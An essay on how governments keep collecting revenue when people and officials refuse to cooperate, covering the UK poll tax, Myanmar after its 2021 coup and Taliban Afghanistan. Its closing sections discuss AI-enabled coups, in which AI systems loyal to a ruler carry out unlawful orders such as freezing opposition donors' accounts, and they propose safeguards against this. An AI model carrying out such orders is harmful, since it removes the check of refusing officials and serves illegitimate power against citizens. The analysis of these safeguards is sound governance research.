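Even an elected government can lose people's cooperation over a single tax. In 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government replaced the local property tax on homes in England and Wales with a poll tax, a flat charge on nearly every adult. A mansion's owner and cleaner owed the same amount if they lived in the same council area. Students and the unemployed, many of whom had never had a local tax bill, owed 20% of the charge. Campaigners organised mass refusal under the slogan "Don't Register, Don't Pay, Don't Collect".

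About eight million people failed to pay the poll tax in its first year. Besley, Jensen and Persson calculate in *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion* that councils failed to collect just under 3% of local tax before the poll tax, and 10 to 15% under it, from 1990 to 1992. Councils still collected most of the money. Those in Wales expected to get 94% of the first year's charge, according to ministers' answers to Parliament in Hansard's *Local government finance*.

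Councils took the non-payers to court. For April 1990 to December 1991, Hansard (1992) records about 11 million summonses and 8.1 million liability orders, which confirm that a person owes the tax. Some people are counted more than once because they owed tax for more than one year.

According to Hansard (1991), the courts had issued 5.7 million of these orders in 23,456 hours of sittings by the end of September 1991, or about one every 15 seconds. The defendant was absent from 4.2 million hearings, according to Statewatch's *UK: Poll tax - millions before the courts*.

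But a liability order doesn't itself collect any money. To deduct the debt from wages, a council had to find out where the debtor worked, and to seize goods, it had to send someone to the house. In Leeds, 90% of non-payers refused to comply with their orders, according to *Tory Government Retreats*, an article in Fifth Estate, an anarchist paper that supported the campaign. By September 1991, courts had issued 2,788 warrants to imprison people, about one for every 2,000 liability orders, but Statewatch counted only 90 people who had gone to prison.

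### Why knowing the debtors wasn't enough

The poll tax was easy to assess, with no income to hide or costs to exaggerate. Besley, Preston and Ridge point out in *Fiscal Anarchy in the U.K.* (1993) that anyone could see what each person owed. A council only had to compare its list of residents with its list of payments.

The chance of detection for anyone on the register was close to 100%, but the expected penalty was still low because councils couldn't pursue millions of debtors at once. Third-party reports and matched invoices have the same weakness. They identify who owes money, but they deter evasion only if most people pay once the authority knows they owe it.

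The register was incomplete. Some people refused to register. Others kept asking questions about the form, all of which the council had to answer, according to *Sinking The Flagship*, a campaigner's account. Courts also ruled that councils couldn't use computer records as evidence of non-payment, so the courts adjourned thousands of cases while the government prepared to change the law.

Besley, Preston and Ridge found that larger bills increased non-payment and that attempts to enforce the tax reduced it. Non-payment was about four percentage points higher in councils controlled by the Labour Party, which opposed the tax, than in otherwise similar councils. Some Labour councils may have been reluctant to pursue people for a tax they opposed, though their residents may also have been angrier.

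Non-payment continued after the government gave in and brought back a property-based tax in 1993. It averaged 6.3% in the next two years, and the councils with the most refusal during the poll tax still had more than the others in 2002. Besley and colleagues explain this with a model in which people feel less shame about not paying if many others didn't pay the year before. The effect fades gradually:

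non-payment after t years = normal rate + initial jump × αᵗ

Here α is the share of excess non-payment that carries over from one year to the next. Suppose non-payment is normally 3% and a hated tax raises it to 13%. If α is 0.7, non-payment is still 10% one year after the tax has gone, 7.9% after two years and 6.4% after three.

The researchers estimated the total loss at 3.9 to 5.5 billion pounds in 2009 prices, about half of it after abolition. They found no similar pattern in the business taxes that the same councils collected, so poor administration is an unlikely explanation. A change in social norms fits the data, although the study can't prove it.

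The same angry voters had much less chance to refuse income tax, because employers withheld most of it from their wages. To stop those payments, the campaign would have had to win over the employers.

### Myanmar after the 2021 coup

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021. Thousands of civil servants walked out, and the junta struggled to issue bills or collect taxes, according to AFP's *Myanmar electricity grid losing spark as people power bites* (2021). The news magazine Frontier Myanmar reported that up to 80% of the electricity ministry's staff refused to work. The strike was especially strong in the local offices that read meters, send bills and take payments.

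Taxpayers also refused to pay. Campaigners urged people not to pay income tax or the commercial tax in shops and restaurants. Ousted members of parliament, acting as a parallel government, declared a six-month tax holiday. The head of the tax department dismissed the campaign's likely impact, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Tax chief brushes off public campaign to starve the regime of revenue*.

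The department's own annual report later showed that revenue fell 35%, from 7.3 trillion kyat to 4.7 trillion, in the year to September 2021. Myanmar Now's *Tax revenue falls by more than a third under coup regime* reports that revenue fell in every category. Revenue from the state lottery, which is voluntary, dropped by 46%.

These figures include four months before the coup, which would make the later fall look smaller. But the pandemic and a shrinking economy also reduced revenue. Abuza (2023), in *The National Unity Government's Revenue Denial Strategy*, puts the economic contraction at 12%, much less than the 35% fall in revenue. Strikes and refusal therefore probably explain a good part of the fall, but the figures don't separate their effect from that of the pandemic and the economy.

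A few large taxpayers may have kept revenue from falling further. *An Enquiry on Tax*, an article in the state outlet Myanmar Digital News, claims that tax revenue hasn't fallen since 2021. It also reports that 4% of the country's 283 tax offices, or about 11, collected 80% of the tax. Taxpayers at those offices calculate their own bills, so a strike by assessors would do less damage there.

### Electricity bills at gunpoint

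Myanmar's electricity boycott was the clearest contest between refusal to pay and force. The parallel government's finance minister, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Electricity Bill Boycott Denies Myanmar Military US $1 Billion in Power Revenues*, said that 98% of customers in the Yangon region and 97% in the Mandalay region weren't paying by September 2021. The minister had an obvious interest in reporting high figures. The estimated loss of 2 trillion kyat, if right, equalled about 40% of that year's tax revenue.

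The junta then sent soldiers to people's homes. Bangkok Post's *Myanmar soldiers collecting bills at gunpoint* describes a teacher who asked what would happen if she refused. A soldier pointed a gun at her, and she went straight to the payment office in her pyjamas. The reporter Richard Paddock describes a man in Mandalay who sold clothes online. Soldiers cut his power line, and he paid after two days because he couldn't work without electricity. More than 300 other people were queuing to pay.

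Most residents of army-controlled cities eventually started paying their electricity bills again, but people in resistance strongholds in Sagaing and Magway didn't, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Electricity boycott buckles in Yangon but powers on in the Dry Zone*. Force therefore worked where soldiers could safely go from door to door. It also helped that the junta could cut off electricity to people who didn't pay. A government can't withhold most tax-funded services this way.

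In Sagaing, resistance groups collected their own taxes. Frontier Myanmar's *Taxing times* reports that many residents were willing to pay, though some complained of unfair burdens and corruption. That fits Levi's theory, since people who refused to fund one government were willing to fund another. But the resistance also had armed men at checkpoints, so not everyone who paid did so freely.

### How the junta replaced the money

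The junta covered the shortfall mainly by borrowing. Government borrowing from the central bank rose from 2.9 trillion kyat in 2020 to 11.7 trillion in 2021, according to figures Abuza obtained from the parallel government. The increase was more than three times the fall in tax revenue. The junta also sold bonds, some of them to banks and insurers owned by the state or its business allies. By mid-2022 it had sold 55 of 107 state-owned factories.

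When a central bank creates money for the government to spend, prices tend to rise and everyone's savings buy less. This works like a tax on people who hold the currency and needs no returns, auditors or collectors, but it does a lot of damage. The dollar cost about 1,300 kyat before the coup and 3,900 by August 2023. State revenue in the 2023–24 budget was about the same in kyat as in 2019–20, so at market exchange rates it was worth a third as much in dollars.

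Myanmar's junta also kept trying to raise more tax. It added a 20,000-kyat tax to SIM cards that had cost 1,000 kyat, and it offered informers up to 30% for reporting businesses that evaded tax. Eight ministries and the capital's city council tried to collect 22 kinds of tax, according to Myanmar Now's *Coup regime pressures restaurants to pay alcohol tax*.

Five years after the coup, tax collection was still weak. Progressive Voice's *Shock Amid Fragility* (2026), a copy of a World Bank analysis, puts the budget deficit for 2025–26 at 5.5% of gross domestic product. Commercial banks now finance more of the deficit, and the central bank somewhat less. The junta has shown that a government can survive for years with a damaged tax system if it controls the currency and the banks.

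### Afghanistan after August 2021

The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021 and kept much of the existing system for collecting revenue. Eight days later, finance ministry officials were briefing the group's finance commission on revenue and on ASYCUDA, the United Nations customs software Afghanistan already used, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *Taliban direct MoF to manage financial activities* (2021). In September the ministry told male employees to return or be marked absent, and told women to wait until it had prepared a suitable workplace, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *Will be counted absent if employees do not attend job* (2021). Employees told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Independent, that the Taliban admitted they weren't experts.

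Alokozai and Payenda (2023), in *Analysing Taliban's Budget Expenditures and Revenues*, give the most useful account of who stayed. Both had worked at the ministry, Payenda as minister. They report that the Taliban kept all the revenue and customs systems and the technical staff who maintained them, but replaced many people in key posts. They don't say how many stayed.

The Taliban had dismissed hundreds of the finance ministry's professional staff, and more than a thousand posts were vacant in August 2022, according to Afghanistan International's *Ministry of Finance Hired Hundreds of Experts & Specialists, Claim Taliban Officials* (2022). In 2025, former guerrillas were working alongside staff from the previous government in a tax department of 280 people, according to *He Was Once a Covert Taliban Operative. Now He's the Friendly Taxman* (2025).

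The Taliban also had their own tax collectors. *Taliban Taxation in Afghanistan* (2022) describes how, as insurgents, they built a system much like a state's, with taxes on harvests, transport and aid projects. Mansfield (2024) gives the example of Mullah Mustafa, who oversaw an insurgent commission that collected an estimated 100 million dollars a year in duties. He later headed the economic commission in Nimroz province.

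Revenue recovered quickly. From late September to late December 2021 the government collected about 400 million dollars, according to USIP, an American research institute. That was less than half the usual amount. In the year to March 2023 it collected 194 billion afghanis (2.2 billion dollars), including 112 billion from customs, according to Taliban figures in KabulNow's *Taliban collects 193 billion Afghanis in revenue* (2023).

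The previous government, the Republic, raised 207 billion afghanis domestically in 2019, including some one-off payments. The Taliban therefore raised nearly as much from a country that had become much poorer. But the Republic also received 189 billion in foreign grants that year, and those had since stopped.

### Why customs held up

Customs officials can collect duty without finding a trader's hidden income, because a lorry has to stop at the border and armed guards can keep it there until the importer pays. Afghanistan had seven main crossings, and it imports essentials that people buy even in a crisis, such as fuel, wheat and medicine.

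The Taliban also took money that officials and local strongmen used to keep. XCEPT's *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2022) uses satellite images and interviews at the borders to estimate that powerful people had taken up to 767 million dollars a year in bribes at official crossings, and that police and soldiers had taken another 650 million at more than 180 roadside checkpoints. The Taliban replaced senior border officials, removed the checkpoints and enforced the Republic's rules on weighing lorries and checking their loads. The customs software, which officials had often bypassed, now ran without interference.

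The size of the gain is uncertain. Clark (2022), in *Taxing the Afghan Nation*, cites World Bank figures that put the Republic's customs revenue at 32 billion afghanis in 2020. GMIC, the Taliban government's media centre, gives 72 billion for roughly the same period, possibly because its figure includes other taxes collected at the border. Customs revenue more than tripled when measured against the World Bank figure, but rose by about half when measured against GMIC's. A weaker currency also increased the duty in afghanis on goods priced in dollars.

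Inland taxes did much worse. Clark found that they had halved by 2022, mainly because businesses had closed and people had lost their jobs. Some people, including a former official in Ghor province, paid out of fear, but others refused. A shopkeeper in Kandahar province thought that 90% of local people hadn't paid their tax demands. In the central highlands, village leaders under-reported the number of households to reduce the bill. The Taliban could force the village to pay, but they depended on the villagers for the household count.

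A drop in bribery, as well as fear, may help explain the recovery. In a World Bank survey of 100 firms in late 2021, 76 said that officials who used to ask for unofficial payments no longer did. Some traders who rejected the Taliban's right to rule may still have preferred one predictable charge to a series of bribes.

### Tax, officials and force compared

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, also relied on existing officials. It ordered many municipal employees back to work under its own supervisors and taxed trade, harvests and wages. For about a year it could also take a share of the salaries that the Iraqi government kept paying civil servants there.

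| Case | What people had to pay | Did officials stay? | Force available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1990–1992 | A bill sent to each adult | Yes, though some councils may have been reluctant | Courts and bailiffs; prison for very few | 10–15% of the tax unpaid |
| Myanmar, taxes | Income tax, sales taxes and others | Thousands of civil servants went on strike | An army facing armed resistance | Revenue down 35% in the first year |
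| Myanmar, electricity in the cities | Household bills | Up to 80% of ministry staff went on strike | Soldiers at the door; disconnection | Mass boycott, then most people paid |
| Afghanistan | Mostly customs duties | Key technical staff did; many managers didn't | Fighters in control of the whole country | Domestic revenue close to its earlier level |
| Mosul | Taxes on trade, harvests and wages | Many did, under orders | Fighters in control of the city | Substantial revenue while the group held the city |

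How much revenue a government loses when people refuse to cooperate seems to depend heavily on the type of tax. Customs duties are easier to enforce than a poll tax because a few hundred armed men can watch seven border crossings, but not 34 million taxpayers. This advantage depends on holding the border. By 2023–24, Myanmar's junta was struggling to hold territory, and it expected 11.5% less customs revenue that year than the elected government had forecast for 2019–20.

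It is harder to tell how much the officials affected revenue. Afghan revenue recovered while key specialists stayed in their jobs, and Myanmar's fell during a mass strike, which suggests that officials' cooperation made a large difference. But Afghan officials had seen one side win the war and had few other jobs to go to, while Myanmar's strikers could hope to bring down the junta. The two countries also relied on different taxes, so it is unclear how much the Taliban would have collected if the customs specialists had left.

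None of these places had a heavily digital economy, or AI that could have done the work of striking officials. British councils sent paper bills, and people in Afghanistan and Myanmar used a lot of cash. Where wages and most purchases pass through a few banks and payroll systems, refusing to pay would be much harder for an individual than it was under the British poll tax. But a strike by the people who run those systems could stop far more revenue than a strike at a local tax office, and none of these cases involved such a strike.

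## Could a small ruling group keep revenue flowing without tax officials?

Myanmar's junta lost a third of its tax revenue while thousands of civil servants were on strike, and the Taliban kept the specialists who ran Afghanistan's customs software. Some writers argue that advanced AI will free rulers from this dependence on officials. No government has tried to collect taxes without officials, so both sides rely on arguments and estimates.

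### Officials who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy going. A civil servant who thinks an order is illegitimate can refuse it, carry it out half-heartedly or tell the public. Replacing civil servants with AI systems loyal only to the leader would remove this check.

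Davidson and his co-authors worry most about soldiers and, among civilian bodies, about those that check the government, such as electoral commissions. But their argument also applies to tax officials. Suppose a new ruler orders the tax authority to freeze the bank accounts of everyone who gave money to an opposition party. Today, several officials would have to draw up the list, approve it and send the orders to the banks, and any of them could refuse or call a journalist. An AI system loyal to the ruler would carry out all of these steps without doing either.

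Forethought adds that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. A tax authority with few auditors has to leave most small mistakes alone. With cheap AI labour, it could audit every critic of the government and find a real mistake on many of their returns.

The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks including public administration, and that can control robots. It also assumes that the AI obeys the leader rather than the law. The authors don't expect such obedience by default, but they think a leader could push for it, especially in a crisis.

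### Fewer taxpayers to please

A related argument is that AI could make states less dependent on taxpayers. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, argues that ordinary people gained influence because modern states came to depend on their work and taxes. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine write that states funded mostly by AI "won't need to rely on people for revenue". *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, makes the same prediction and concludes that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

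If this is right, collecting tax would also become easier. A state that got most of its money from five AI companies would need only a few assessments.

Both The Intelligence Curse and *Position* compare AI revenue with oil revenue, which is supposed to make governments neglect their people. The comparison is weaker than it sounds. The economist Paul Krugman calls this "resource curse" idea familiar but controversial. *Position* supports it by saying that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. *When Capital Buys Intelligence* contrasts Equatorial Guinea, where little of the oil money reaches the public, with Norway, where it pays for social services. A common explanation is that Norway was already a well-run democracy when it found oil. A group that had just seized power would have more in common with Equatorial Guinea's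 government than with Norway's.

The state must also be able to tax the AI companies. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out that the profits from American AI stay in the United States, while a country like Britain pays licence fees for foreign AI. Those profits go abroad, and Britain may struggle to tax them.

Relying on five companies would also give each of them more power than any ordinary taxpayer has. If one company paid a fifth of all revenue and then refused to pay, the ruler would notice the loss within weeks. The ruler could take the company over, but would then have to run it.

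### Britain without tax officials

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), publishes enough detail to estimate what would happen if its staff disappeared. HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports revenue of £966.4 billion and 66,416 full-time equivalent staff. The House of Commons Library puts all public receipts that year at about £1,232 billion. The difference includes the main taxes on occupying property, which local councils collect.

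Suppose all of HMRC's staff left at once, but contractors kept the existing software running and banks and employers carried on as before. Suppose also that the economy didn't change and people were no angrier with the government than they are now. The software would still send bills and reminders, but nobody would audit a return, update a rule or seize anything.

The revenue figures in the table come from HMRC. The percentages are the author's estimates of how much of today's revenue would still arrive. "Long run" means after ten years or more.

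| Tax | Revenue, 2025–26 (£ billion) | After one month | After two years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax and National Insurance collected through employers | 474.5 | 98% | 92% | 80% |
| VAT, after refunds | 186.9 | 93% | 70% | 45% |
| Company tax | 95.4 | 95% | 70% | 45% |
| Income tax and National Insurance on self-employment and other self-reported income | 64.1 | 85% | 55% | 35% |
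| Property taxes, mostly on purchases | 15.0 | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| Customs duties | 5.0 | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Everything else, such as capital gains tax and fuel duty | 125.5 | 95% | 75% | 55% |
| Total | 966.4 | About 95% | About 80% | About 65% |

Tax on wages would hold up best because employers deduct it before paying employees. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) estimates that only 4.0% of income tax, National Insurance and capital gains tax now goes unpaid. At first, the losses would come mainly from struggling employers who deducted the tax and kept it. Later, more small employers would pay part of the wages in cash.

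VAT revenue would fall faster, largely because of refunds. HMRC pays back £115.7 billion of the £302.6 billion it charges, or 38 pence in every pound. Fraudulent refunds cost £46 million in 2025–26, and HMRC says it prevented another £921 million. Without staff to respond to new frauds, the losses could grow quickly, as they did with Denmark's dividend refunds. The software could block all refunds, but many honest exporters would run out of cash.

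Whether companies would keep paying tax depends on their size. According to TaxWatch's *The tax gap seems to be getting worse*, 4.3% of the corporation tax due from large businesses goes unpaid, compared with 45% for small ones. Large companies would probably keep filing returns, because shareholders and outside accountants expect it, but they would choose valuations and internal prices that reduced their tax. HMRC's work on the largest and most complex businesses brought in £15.8 billion in 2024–25. Many small companies would probably stop paying once they saw others do so without penalty.

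The same is true of the self-employed. TaxWatch estimates that 29% of the tax due on individuals' business income goes unpaid even with HMRC fully staffed. Property buyers have less choice about paying, since they normally can't register a purchase without showing that they have dealt with the tax. Customs duties held up well in Afghanistan, but in Britain they are too small to make up for losses from other taxes.

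During the pandemic, HMRC paused most debt collection and almost all court action, and the tax system kept working. Some of the cost came years later, when the tax that HMRC gave up on rose from £7.2 billion in 2024–25 to £12.8 billion in 2025–26, partly because of the backlog. But taxpayers knew that enforcement would return, so the pause is weak evidence of what they would do if it never did.

The long-run estimates are the least certain. HMRC says its compliance work raised or protected £50.2 billion in 2025–26. The table implies that, after two years, the government would be losing about £186 billion a year, so most of that loss comes from an assumption about how quickly people would stop paying voluntarily. The total also depends heavily on employers. If they eventually handed over half of today's wage taxes instead of 80%, the government would keep about half of its revenue in the long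 run instead of 65%.

Even half would be over £450 billion a year, far more than Britain spends on its army and police. A ruling group that didn't care about hospitals or pensions could survive on much less revenue than an elected government.

Replacing workers with AI could reduce revenue more than losing the tax officials would. If it halved revenue from taxes on wages, Britain would lose about £237 billion a year, two and a half times what corporation tax raises now. At the current 25% rate, the government would need about £950 billion of extra taxable profit to replace that money, and foreign AI companies might receive much of that profit.

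### Engineers, banks and employers can refuse too

A ruler who no longer needs tax officials still needs the people who handle the money. Suppose ten payroll companies each process 5% of the tax withheld from British wages. If three of them refused to pass it on, the treasury would lose about £6 billion a month. The managers of three companies could therefore do serious damage, whereas it took millions of people to defeat the poll tax.

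But a government can threaten three companies much more easily than millions of households. It can fine them, withdraw their licences or install its own managers. Over time, AI might also run the payroll companies and the banks. Forethought argues that strikes in general could lose their force if AI can do the strikers' work.

This is more convincing for the long run than for the first weeks, when a ruler would have to rely on existing systems. AI also depends on people to run the data centres, provide the electricity and replace broken chips. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* concedes that even an army of autonomous weapons would need supply chains and maintenance.

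AI would therefore reduce the number of people whose refusal matters, perhaps to a few thousand, but probably not to zero for a long time. A few thousand engineers and managers could be more likely to refuse than 66,416 tax officials, because a small group can organise more easily, or less likely, because a ruler can afford to pay each of them very well.

### Tax software needs constant repair

The table assumes that contractors keep the software running, which is a lot of work. HMRC only recently retired a 50-year-old VAT mainframe, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary documents. HMRC's defences blocked about 23.35 billion potential security threats in 2025–26, all but roughly 12 million (0.05%) of them automatically. Tax rules also change every year, and someone has to update the software each time. If nobody did this work, the long-run estimates would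 be far too high.

Maintaining the tax software is the easiest of the officials' jobs to hand over to AI. A capable system could read a new tax law, update the software, test it and respond to attacks. A ruler could also make the job simpler by scrapping most tax reliefs. Even outdated rules wouldn't necessarily reduce revenue, since inflation pushes people into higher tax bands when nobody raises the thresholds.

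The harder problem is finding out when the software is wrong. In Denmark, independent auditors and an ombudsman investigated the failed debt system and published their findings. A group that had seized power might close such bodies, and people afraid of the government are less likely to complain about a wrong bill. An error that bankrupted honest businesses could then continue for years.

### Evaders learn what nobody checks

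People have time to find weaknesses in software that never changes. Suppose it pays every VAT refund claim below £5,000 without checking it. Once a few fraudsters discover this, thousands of people can claim £4,900. HMRC already deals with criminals who change their methods. In 2025–26 it had to change its systems in response to a sharp rise in criminals taking over newly registered VAT accounts before the real owners could.

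An AI auditor could adapt too, changing its checks each week, and it could examine every return. HMRC, which deals with about 40 million individuals and 5.7 million businesses, carried out 306,000 compliance checks in 2025–26. HMRC says AI and advanced analytics already helped it protect or recover £10 billion, though much of this came from software choosing cases for staff to investigate.

AI would help much less with income that leaves no record. HMRC relies partly on the public to find such income, and people sent it 170,992 reports of suspected cheating in 2025–26. Some informants would help any government that paid them, and HMRC now offers 15% to 30% of the tax recovered in some large cases. Others would not help a group that had seized power illegally.

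### Someone has to carry out the penalties

Software can freeze a bank account, but it can't tow away a van or search an office, and the obvious substitute for tax staff in that work would be the police. If 1% of Britain's 5.7 million businesses refused to pay, and two officers spent half a day visiting each one, the visits would take about 260 officers working full-time for a year. If 20% refused, they would take about 5,200.

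A determined government could find that many officers, but the calculation is optimistic because it allows only one visit to each business, with no time to find hidden goods, store them or deal with a crowd outside. The visits might also bring in little money directly, so the police would have to frighten other businesses into paying. In a joint operation against high-risk shops in 2025–26, HMRC visited 362 premises, and the visits led to the seizure of £55,000 in cash and £244,000 in goods, or about £830 per visit.

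Robots could eventually do some of this work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production could bring below $1. At that price, a government could afford to send one to every late payer. But Forethought says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all physical tasks, and entering a building whose owner wants to keep them out is one of the harder ones.

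Police officers can refuse orders, just as tax officials can. The argument therefore depends more on who controls armed force than on who controls the tax software. A group with obedient police or robots could collect a lot of money even with a crude tax system, but without them it could not overcome a mass refusal to pay, however accurate its bills were.

If AI did all the office work and an obedient force carried out the penalties, the author's long-run estimate for Britain would rise from about 65% of today's revenue to about 90%. Most of the remaining loss would come from cash sales, falsely claimed costs and small companies. The higher estimate still assumes people are as willing to pay as they are now, which is unlikely after a seizure of power.

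### What would keep refusal possible?

Forethought proposes several safeguards against AI-enabled coups, some designed mainly for armies. Tax authorities could adapt them, but each would have drawbacks in normal times.

The most direct safeguard is to train government AI to refuse unlawful orders, such as an order to freeze the accounts of opposition donors. The drawback is that it would sometimes refuse lawful ones. If it handled ten million enforcement actions a year and wrongly refused one in a thousand, staff would have to deal with 10,000 extra cases. It also might be unable to tell which orders were lawful if a court and a president disagreed about the law.

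After a seizure of power, most tax collection would look the same as before. Deducting income tax from a nurse's wages would still appear lawful, so an AI that refused only unlawful orders would keep funding an unlawful government. Myanmar's striking officials, by contrast, refused to do even their ordinary work. Few governments would accept an AI that could decide to stop collecting all taxes, because a mistake could leave them unable to pay pensions.

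Putting the check on spending might be safer. HMRC passes most of the money it collects to a central government account, and a separate body could run a system that releases the money only under a budget approved by parliament. In ordinary times, this would delay payments whenever parliament was late with a budget.

A second safeguard is to buy AI from several independent suppliers. If one company's system calculated tax bills and another's had to approve account freezes, a ruler would need to control both. Forethought recommends this mainly for military AI, where it would also make a secret loyalty harder for one supplier to build in. However, the software would be more complicated, and the suppliers would have to coordinate better than the suppliers of Denmark's debt system did.

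Governments could also require human approval. If two officials each spent 15 minutes on every one of HMRC's 306,000 yearly compliance checks, the work would take about 100 full-time staff, which is cheap. Approving every routine bill would cost much more and achieve less, because people who approve hundreds of cases a day stop reading them. The clerk who approved Denmark's dividend refunds stopped hardly any fraud. The approvers would also need protection from dismissal, or a ruler could replace them with people who always agree.

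Finally, different bodies could hold different parts of the tax data. A ruler who wanted a list of opponents with their employers, bank accounts and homes would then need several organisations to cooperate. Britain, by contrast, is combining its data. HMRC's new customer registry joins up its records across taxes and benefits, and holds 97 million of them. HMRC expects it to help people get their tax right. Splitting the data again would help fraudsters by slowing the matching that makes evasion difficult. As a compromise, software could match records automatically, but anyone searching for a named person or group would need a second body's permission.

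A ruler who already had enough power could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought thinks they would still help, partly because some leaders would try to seize power only if they saw an easy opportunity. It also expects safeguards that impose little burden in ordinary times to last longer, because a leader would find it harder to justify removing them. This is a reason for tax authorities to prefer strict checks on a few drastic measures, such as mass account freezes, over requiring an official to sign every bill.
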